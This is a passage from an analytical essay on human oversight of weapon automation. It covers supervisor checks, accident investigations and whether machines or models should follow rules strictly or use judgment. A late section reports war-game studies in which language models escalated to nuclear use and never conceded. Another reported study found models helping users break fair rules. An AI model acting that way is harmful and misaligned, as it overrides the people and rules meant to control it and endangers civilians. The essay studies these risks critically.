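| 600 | 60 | 3.1 | 56.9 |

Faster software therefore adds errors without adding corrections, unless the army also adds officers. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports a similar limit in a small laboratory study, in which 18 people classified objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. The results fitted a model in which each decision took 12 seconds, so people handled ten objects properly and guessed at random on the rest.

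The officer could do better than random selection by using old labels and conflicting reports to choose which cases to check. If the 34 cases chosen included half of the 30 errors, the officer would catch 13 or 14 of those 15. The army could also put every unchecked recommendation on hold, as it could with expired labels, but this would delay correct strikes. One Israeli officer reported 20 seconds per target for Lavender, which would leave no time for an independent check, though Kahn and colleagues think that figure is probably wrong.

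### Six checks on the supervision

Someone who has to judge whether human control of a system is real could ask these questions.

| Check | Question | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Can the supervisor see evidence that the machine did not use? | The screen shows only the machine's score and summary |
| Enough time | Does the number of cases per shift, times the minutes per check, fit into the shift? | The backlog grows unless people skip checks |
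| Power to stop | Can the supervisor halt the system alone, before it fires? | A halt needs permission from someone who may not answer |
| No penalty | What happened to the last person who stopped it by mistake? | Refusals need a written defence and approvals do not |
| Planted errors | What share of deliberate errors does the supervisor catch? | Nobody has measured it |
| Record of disagreement | How often does the supervisor refuse, and why? | The log contains only approvals |

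Extra work can act as a penalty even when no one is punished. If refusing a target means half an hour of paperwork, each refusal takes the officer in the example as long as about 18 approvals. The mode also matters, because research cited by Kahn and colleagues shows that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. In automatic mode, stopping a correct shot is an action, while letting a wrong one happen is inaction, so a supervisor who fears blame has a reason not to intervene.

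Planted errors are false recommendations that trainers mix in with the real ones and remove before anyone can act on them. Airport security staff get similar practice when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This practice matters most with accurate machines. Kahn and colleagues quote a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who sees only one real error a month may stop looking for them, and a planted error every day gives the supervisor a reason to continue.

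Trainers should plant errors late in a shift as well as early. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not help alert participants detect or classify targets, but detection with the cues did not worsen with fatigue.

### Reading a disagreement rate

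Suppose the log shows that the officer refused one recommendation out of 300. A commander might take this as proof of an excellent machine, and a critic might see a rubber stamp. The expected rate of disagreement is

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,a$$

so a low $r$ can come from a machine that makes few errors or from a supervisor who catches few. If 0.33% of recommendations are wrong and the officer catches all of them, the log shows one refusal. It also shows one if 10% are wrong and the officer catches one in 30.

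Planted errors can help show whether an officer refuses few recommendations because the machine is rarely wrong or because the officer misses its errors. In a hypothetical test, an officer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, so the detection rate $d$ is about 75%. If 10% of the machine's 300 real recommendations were wrong, we would expect this officer to have refused about 22 of them. A single refusal suggests that the machine is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the officer had caught only one of the 40 planted errors, the same log would be compatible with a machine that is wrong 13% of the time. This inference holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, because an officer who spots misplaced coordinates may still miss a civilian misidentified because of a borrowed phone.

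A near-zero refusal rate does not show that the machine's recommendations were right, because a supervisor who overlooks the same things as the machine will approve its mistakes. It is still a reason to test the supervisor. Nor does a high refusal rate show that a supervisor catches errors, since a supervisor could refuse 40% of recommendations from habit or prejudice and still approve most of the wrong ones.

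### When the machine is right

People also overrule machines that are correct. In the face-matching experiment on time pressure, participants on average did better with the system's help than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone. They missed its rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions.

Kahn and colleagues report a much larger effect, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The paper says they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have received AI advice about 524 times in all. The paper counts 516 trials, nearly all of them. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason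 to change it.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, 10 of them wrongly, and a supervisor rejects half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones. The review prevents five wrong attacks and blocks about 50 correct ones. For strikes on buildings, this could do more good than harm, because a blocked strike can go ahead the next day after a second look. If the targets were incoming missiles, the supervisor would cause a disaster by letting about 50 of them through.

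Delay alone can have the same result. If a rocket takes 40 seconds to reach a base, the radar takes five seconds to classify it, and the interceptor takes 20 to reach it, the supervisor has 15 seconds to decide. A supervisor who takes 12 seconds per object, as in the laboratory model, can approve one shot in time, but not five. As with Patriot, the supervisor can do the most good beforehand, by checking the weapon's criteria and operating mode.

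## Finding out afterwards whether the rule, the machine or the operator failed

Even a well-supported supervisor will sometimes fail to stop a wrong shot, and investigators then have to work out what failed. The first official description may be too vague to show them. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Middle East in December 2026 after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. That phrase could describe a bad rule, a faulty sensor or a pilot's mistake, each of which would need a different remedy.

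Investigators can separate these causes by asking four questions in order.

| Question | Records needed | What a "no" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine do what its specification said? | Raw sensor data, software version, settings, a log of every output | A malfunction or coding fault |
| Did the specification match the order? | The order, the coded criteria, and the name of whoever translated one into the other | An engineer's specification error |
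| Did the order match the purpose? | A statement of the purpose, written before the event and separate from the criteria | A commander's specification error |
| Did the supervisor have the means to see the mismatch? | Screen contents, button presses, voice recordings, workload, time available | Poor design, staffing or training |

If the last answer is yes and the supervisor still allowed the shot, the operator failed too.

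In the case of the child at the fuel base, the first two answers are yes. The third is no because the order went against the commander's purpose, and the fourth is no because the supervisor's screen showed nothing wrong.

Investigators should ask all four questions, even after the answer to one is no. When a Patriot battery shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18, the answer to the first question was no, because the system had reported a missile that did not exist. An investigator who stopped there would have tried to fix the radar interference and missed the settings that turned an order to get ready into an attack.

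Investigators need an extra record for trained models, which contain no written rule that they can read. An army would have to keep the exact version of the model and the sensor data it received. Investigators could then rerun the model on that data and change one detail at a time, for example by replacing the farmer's hoe with a spade.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The ship's crew labelled the plane an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. Some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing the whole time. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

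The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), drew on the system's data tapes and concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". The tapes showed that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Engineers also used them to reconstruct every button press the operators had made.

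Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely on four crew members who remembered a descent that never happened. The Pentagon's first public account made the same mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

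The F-14 label probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the plane, but the area from which his equipment accepted transponder replies stayed near the airport until somebody moved it by hand. A reply from a parked fighter could therefore appear to come from the airliner. Fogarty recommended looking into a mode that would make the area follow the selected aircraft.

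That recommendation and the complaints about the displays belong under the second question. Aegis had no automated rule for identifying airliners, so the comparison here is between the system's specification and what its crew needed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude. Operators could read it on smaller displays, but no indicator showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle they had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper.

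At least one engineer had foreseen the difficulty. Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that he had argued for such an indicator until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. According to Ding's article, *Machine Failing*, managers objected that screen space was limited, that operators could have too much to read, and that the width of the radar beam could confuse the calculation. Jaffe's supervisor also claimed that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

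### Was the rule wrong too?

Accounts of the Vincennes pay less attention to whether the rule failed than to whether the machine or the operator did, but that question may matter as much. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the United States told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted within the rules of engagement, given what his crew told him, and recommended no change to the rules.

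Many of the signs that counted against the airliner also fitted an ordinary flight to Dubai. It took off from an airport shared by military and civilian aircraft, flew towards the ship and gave off no identifiable radar signals. The pilot's silence was also weak evidence of hostile intent. The warnings were sent on distress frequencies and did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. An aircraft above 25,000 feet would probably not have seemed a threat, but air traffic control had assigned this short flight 14,000 feet.

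Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter. He wrote that even without the F-14 label, the plane would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A better display or a more careful crew could have saved the airliner if Crist was right. On Crowe's view, the rule itself put the plane in danger, because a civilian plane had almost no way to prove it was harmless.

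On the fourth question, the captain and his adviser were in different positions. Rogers was directing the gun battle and had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He relied on his air defence adviser, who passed on the report of a descent without checking it. Crist wrote that a quick look at the display directly in front of the adviser would have shown the plane climbing.

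*The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), recounts that the captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw that the plane was climbing steadily, saw no fighter signals, and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gunfight. Rogers was under pressure partly by his own choice, since he had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. The Navy left that detail out of the first public version of the inquiry.

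Nobody has fully explained the report of a descent. Navy medical staff suggested that under stress a crew member had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the crew member might have read the falling distance as a falling altitude. Cox gives a third explanation, in which the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer accurately described the jet, which was descending towards its carrier.

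Fogarty ruled out confusion between two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not clearly rule out the reuse of 4474. If Cox is right, the software should have warned operators when it reassigned a number, and it is too simple to conclude that the crew misread the data.

The Vincennes case still differs from that of the sentry gun because the machine's data were right and people acted against them. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But an automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner, even with the correct altitude, if its program treated every silent, approaching aircraft as hostile.

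### Three theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about where accidents like this begin. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts affect each other in ways nobody can foresee and one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Organisations struggle to manage such systems because the complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, while the speed requires central control.

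Researchers on high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They studied groups that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews, and attributed the low accident rate to experience, a habit of learning from failure and a willingness to defer to whoever knows most.

Ding thinks both theories start too late. Under the "waterfall" method of buying software, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes cost too much.

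| Theory | What investigators should find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | A surprising combination of events | Simplify the system or allow more time |
| High-reliability organisations | Inexperienced crews, ignored warnings, people afraid to object | Better training and freedom to question |
| Software procurement | Predictable problems that operators had no chance to raise in time | Let operators test early versions |

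Ding's evidence on the Vincennes is good. Besides Jaffe's account, he cites a congressional audit that criticised the realism of Aegis tests. The audit was published three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews months before, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. Jaffe, by contrast, was recalling an argument from nearly half a century earlier.

The Patriot cases support Ding's theory less consistently. The misclassification behind the Tornado's loss was a known problem before the war, which fits his theory, but the gap in the crews' training better fits the theory of high-reliability organisations. Ding grants that the F/A-18's loss best fits normal accidents theory, because the false tracks came from radars interacting in a way that developers would have struggled to predict.

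His third accident is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The crew became confused about which touch-screen station was controlling the ship. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists about the new controls, and crews it later surveyed overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. The McCain's sailors were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system.

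*Machine Failing* describes software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users, and when the program began to fail under the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. This shows that working closely with users can speed up repairs. But the example covers only one 17-day operation with a planning tool, where a mistake would have done much less harm than a mistake with a missile.

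The larger weakness is the choice of cases. All three accidents involved waterfall development, but so did much of the military software that caused no accident. If 90% of systems were built this way and the method had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would still all involve it 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). To show that the method causes accidents, researchers would need to compare accident rates for similar systems built in different ways. Ding's cases do show that investigators who start with the events of the battle can miss causes from decades earlier.

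More than one of these theories can be true at once. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units fell short of high-reliability organisations, and criticises the "irreversible waterfall" of procurement. But an Army investigator later told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks specialists can usually foresee which errors an automated system will produce but not when, so Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the timing of the shootdowns better than the kind of error involved.

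### Why the nearest person gets the blame

Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Navy's 153-page report and none to RCA, which had built Aegis. Time's headline, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, summed up the early coverage. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon nevertheless decided to change the displays. That decision is hard to explain if the crew were the whole problem.

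In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. The person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

The records make it easier to blame the operator, because a log shows who pressed the button and when, but not who rejected an altitude indicator ten years earlier. An expert on military accidents also told Ding that boards of inquiry usually consist of operational officers who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. Replacing a captain is also much quicker than redesigning a fleet's software.

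The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status before White's death nearly became such a crumple zone. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended that a general reprimand him for failing to do so. Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He wrote that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

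The Washington Post reported that Central Command later said "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the officer may never have received the reprimand. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

Investigators could test a judgment like the board's more fairly by mixing the recorded data with recordings of real missiles and playing them to 20 officers with the same training, without telling them which is which. If 16 of the 20 fail to abort the shot at White, reprimanding one officer will do little to protect the next pilot. If only two fail, the board has a much stronger case.

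Sometimes the machine and the people operating it are both at fault. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes failures in the ship's friend-or-foe system that the sailors on watch did not know about. The Navy found related software problems across the fleet and has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults. Its investigators still put most of the blame on the captain, whom the Navy removed about a month after the shootdown.

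Breaking Defense reported that they also criticised others on board for relying too much on the ship's technology. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a fleet commander admitting that he failed to assess the total risk. But the Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor training, backup and cohesion, and leaves out the faulty equipment.

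The two Aegis inquiries also used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had acted on, while the later investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain by everything available to him. Rogers would have looked worse under the second standard, because the correct altitude was on his crew's displays. An armed force that chose its standard before an accident would be less able to adjust the verdict to suit the person being judged.

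### When nobody could have predicted the shot

Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the possibility that there is no right person to blame. He argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death, and he considered three candidates for a death caused by an autonomous weapon.

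The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict or control its choices. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander, who sends the weapon into battle but does not select the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible. Later writers call this problem a responsibility gap.

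The sentry gun leaves no gap in responsibility, because a commander wrote "anyone" and an engineer turned that word into a criterion. Sparrow's argument applies better to the patrol drone, which learned to provoke villagers without anyone telling it to.

Critics reply that even in that case, people decided to train the drone on that score, approve it and send it out. A zookeeper who opens a lion's cage cannot predict whom the lion will attack, but is plainly responsible for the attack. Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that commanders are responsible for the risks of ordinary weapons such as artillery, but thought that holding them responsible became less fair as the machine made more of the decisions.

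Blame depends largely on what the commander knew. If tests suggest that a gun will wrongly shoot someone in one of every 1,000 encounters, a commander who puts it on a path that 230 villagers use each day should expect a death about every four days, even without knowing who will die. It would be odd to excuse the commander on the grounds that the gun selected the victim.

Sparrow's argument is strongest when designers and commanders have tested a weapon carefully and it still kills in a way none of them could reasonably have foreseen. Perhaps nobody then deserves punishment, but the army can still owe the victims' families an explanation, compensation and a corrected rule. The families in Minab are still waiting for the Pentagon to publish its explanation.

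A more common difficulty may be that many people each make a small, defensible decision, and afterwards each can blame another. An army could reduce this by having one named officer accept responsibility in writing before a weapon goes into use. The officer would need the power to see the test results, change the rule and refuse the weapon. Without that power, the officer would only be someone chosen in advance to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

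## Choosing between predictable obedience and judgment

The officer who signs for a weapon also has to decide whether it must follow its rule exactly or whether a person or a capable AI model can depart from the rule when following it would defeat its purpose. The child at the fuel base died because nothing in the system had that power. But a person or model with that power can also depart from the rule when the rule is right.

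### The case for strict obedience

People can plan around a machine that always does the same thing. Villagers who know that a gun fires at anyone who crosses a line after nine can keep their children behind that line. Friendly pilots can fly home safely along a corridor if they know that no battery ever fires into it. It is harder to plan around a guard who decides each case on its merits.

Fixed rules also help testers. If commanders object to what a gun does in a test, engineers can find the condition responsible, change it and check the correction. Every identical gun will have the same bad rule, but the same correction will work on all of them.

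Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, compared robots with soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until somebody shoots at it. It does not feel fear or want to avenge a dead friend. People under stress also tend to see what they expect and ignore the rest, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a non-combatant or damaging property.

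The survey is good evidence that some soldiers behave badly, but it doesn't show that robots would behave better. Arkin claimed only that they eventually could. Removing anger also prevents only the errors that anger causes. Nobody has suggested that the crew who shot down the Tornado were angry, and a machine using the same criteria would have fired too.

### The case for judgment

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes a 2004 patrol in Afghanistan, when he was an Army Ranger in a small team on a hilltop near the Pakistani border. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats and kept looking at them. The soldiers later realised she had a radio and was reporting their position. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfight forced the team to withdraw.

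In Scharre's reading, the law of war allowed the team to shoot the girl, because scouting for the enemy counts as taking part in the fighting and the law sets no minimum age for that. Nobody on the team suggested it. A robot that attacked every lawful target would have killed her. Some lawyers would dispute Scharre's reading, because under Red Cross guidance from 2009, soldiers should not kill a person they could safely capture. Military lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this.

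A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but it would protect this girl only because somebody had anticipated a case like hers. The soldiers held their fire without needing such a rule, although their restraint led to the fighters finding them.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro compares killing in war with a criminal trial, which requires people who can consider the particular case and question whether a rule fits it. A machine that matches a person against criteria does not do this, so Asaro regards the killing as arbitrary even when the target is a real fighter. His objection does not depend on error rates, so improving the software would not resolve it. One could reply that villagers would probably prefer the system that kills fewer of them, and that an artillery crew does not consider each victim individually either.

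In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic put more weight on feelings. They argued that compassion can stop a soldier from killing when the rules would allow it, as happened on Scharre's hilltop. But the soldiers in Arkin's survey had feelings too, so the argument is incomplete without an account of when compassion outweighs other feelings.

### When judgment pays

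A simple model can show what the choice depends on. Let $g$ be the share of situations that the rule gets wrong, $c$ the share of those that judgment corrects, and $m$ the share of all other situations in which judgment wrongly departs from the rule. Let $L$ be the harm when a wrong rule goes ahead and $K$ the harm of a wrong departure. Strict obedience then causes an average harm of $gL$ per situation, and judgment causes $g(1-c)L + (1-g)mK$. Judgment is better when

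$$g\,c\,L > (1-g)\,m\,K$$

Suppose the rule is wrong in 0.1% of situations, and judgment corrects 80% of those but wrongly departs from the rule in 1% of the others. Let $L$, the harm from obeying a wrong rule, be 100 units. If $K$, the harm from wrongly departing from the rule, is 1 unit, judgment prevents an average of 0.08 units of harm per situation and causes 0.01, so judgment does less harm overall. If $K$ is 10, judgment still prevents 0.08 units but causes 0.10, so obedience is better.

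For the sentry gun, $K$ is mostly the harm of sparing a raider. It could be 1 if guards behind the gun can deal with him, and 10 if the gun is the last protection for the fuel. The table gives totals for 100,000 situations. All the numbers here are made up.

| Case | Harm prevented by judgment | Harm caused by judgment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards behind the gun ($K=1$) | 8,000 | 999 | Judgment |
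| Gun is the last protection ($K=10$) | 8,000 | 9,990 | Obedience |
| Last protection, but half as many wrong departures | 8,000 | 4,995 | Judgment |
| Guards behind the gun, and a rule that is wrong only once in 100,000 situations | 80 | 1,000 | Obedience |

Judgment looks bad in the second row because it departs from the rule too readily. If a supervisor knew the true probability $p$ that the rule was wrong in a particular case, it would make sense to depart only when $pL > (1-p)K$, which means when

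$$p > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

With $K$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, the threshold is about 9%. Applying this threshold with accurate probabilities would never do worse on average than following the rule. The danger comes from people and models that assign a 50% probability when they should assign 2%.

The hardest number to find is $g$, because a commander who knew which situations the rule got wrong would rewrite the rule. Showing test scenes to commanders who have not read the rule would give a rough estimate of $g$. Testers can measure $c$ by planting errors and $m$ by mixing in correct cases.

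The averages also don't show how errors cluster. If one AI model controls every gun, its mistaken departures from orders may all happen on the same night, after an enemy learns what makes it hold fire.

### Human judgment under missile attack

The shootdown by USS Gettysburg in December 2024 shows how little judgment can correct when people expect an attack. The cruiser had rejoined its carrier group only days earlier. That night, the Houthis answered American strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two jets were still approaching the carrier. Air Force Times reported that the crew had them tagged as "unknown". According to TWZ, a helicopter landing on the cruiser had restricted its radar until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

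The captain mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile and fired. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet. It also targeted a third but did not fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes afterward the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire. Investigators concluded that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

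No rule required the captain to fire rather than wait, and other people in the group knew where the jets were. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the ship's data link and friend-or-foe system were working, which is close to Arkin's point about stress. A strict rule might have done better, depending on the rule. A ban on firing into the carrier's landing path would have saved the jets but opened a route for a real missile. A rule to fire at every unidentified object heading for the carrier would have required the captain to fire at the jets too.

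On 1 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within a short time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) described that report as uncorroborated, but the damage does fit it. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) reasons that three hits without a death suggest small air-to-air missiles more than heavy ones from the ground.

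If the report is right, a trained pilot mistook a friendly jet for an enemy three times. Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when electronic means fail, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The public evidence does not show whether the pilot skipped that step or looked and still saw an enemy. If the pilot skipped it, strict obedience to the rule would probably have saved all three jets.

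He had some reason to expect one. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had just bombed an American base in Kuwait from two fighters. That week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the American F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 also went down after Iranian drone and missile attacks. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the same crews correctly left alone. But the cases weaken the assumption that a person with the power to hold fire will use it when it matters.

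### Language models in war games

Language models can often detect when following a rule would defeat its purpose, so they are the most plausible candidates for machine judgment. Several researchers have used war games to test what models do when they can choose their own actions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The 95% figure in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London,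 2026) is for nuclear threats and posturing, which are much more common than use.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and a simulated accident then turned it into all-out war.

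Every game ended with a winner, so a model that treated winning as its goal had little reason to concede anything. Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine could win a war game on points while sacrificing national survival. The models may have obeyed the game's rules too literally, which would make their behaviour another specification error as well as a failure of judgment.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. They add that such games reveal how models behave but little about how human leaders do. This is a fair objection to using models in place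 of human players, but it has less force for someone deciding whether to give a model discretion, who wants to know how models behave. Even then, a stylised game is a weak guide to behaviour in a real command post.

A much larger test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, and the researchers asked every version five times. In the crises that could escalate, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

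Part of the gap between the studies may come from the length of the games. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, would choose it at least once in about a third of 20-turn games ($1-0.98^{20}$). That is still well below Payne's figures, so pressure from an opponent and a scoreboard probably matters too.

For anyone who values predictability, the most troubling result is that a model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows some randomness, so an army could make a model more consistent. But consistency would not make it restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

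The leader's country also affected the answers. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect good judgment, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some models took account of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Drinkall tested older models in simulated conventional wars and found that their tolerance for harm grew as a crisis went on. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, which may have made the models more likely to use it.

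Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people, though Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Without more such comparisons, it is hard to say whether a model would be worse than the person it replaced.

Pattison and colleagues came closest to measuring $c$ and $m$, in a study that involved no weapons. They asked models for help with breaking both fair and bad rules. The models helped in 24.6% of the cases with a bad rule and 4.2% of those with a fair one. If these figures stand in for $c$ and $m$, a system using judgment is about six times as likely to depart from a bad rule as from a good one. In the made-up case with guards behind the gun, it would have to be about ten times as likely for judgment to do better than obedience.

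Grok 4 helped people break 58.0% of the bad rules but also 33.5% of the fair ones, so it was less than twice as likely to depart from a bad rule as from a fair one. Holding fire is very different from answering a chat request, and a weapon's rates could be better or worse. An army should ask for both rates, since a model can look better on the first simply by ignoring rules more often.

### The freedom to refuse

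People who may depart from an order can correct a mistake in it. They can also refuse to do what the controller really wants.

On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German official mistakenly announced that citizens could travel to the West immediately. Thousands of people gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte describes what followed in *The Collapse* (2014). Harald Jäger, the senior officer on duty, repeatedly telephoned his superiors, who told him to let out the loudest people and stamp their papers so that they could not come back. The crowd kept growing, and at about half past eleven Jäger, whose guards had guns, opened the barrier on his own authority. An automated gate would have stayed shut without a valid order to open, and an automated gun programmed to stop unauthorised crossings would have fired.

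*Losing Humanity* argues that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to shoot their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear such a revolt.

A soldier's refusal is an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and later imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. The freedom to disobey can also threaten an elected government. In April 1961, four French generals seized power in Algiers in defiance of President de Gaulle. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts refused to follow them. The generals would not have met that resistance from machines that obeyed whoever held the codes.

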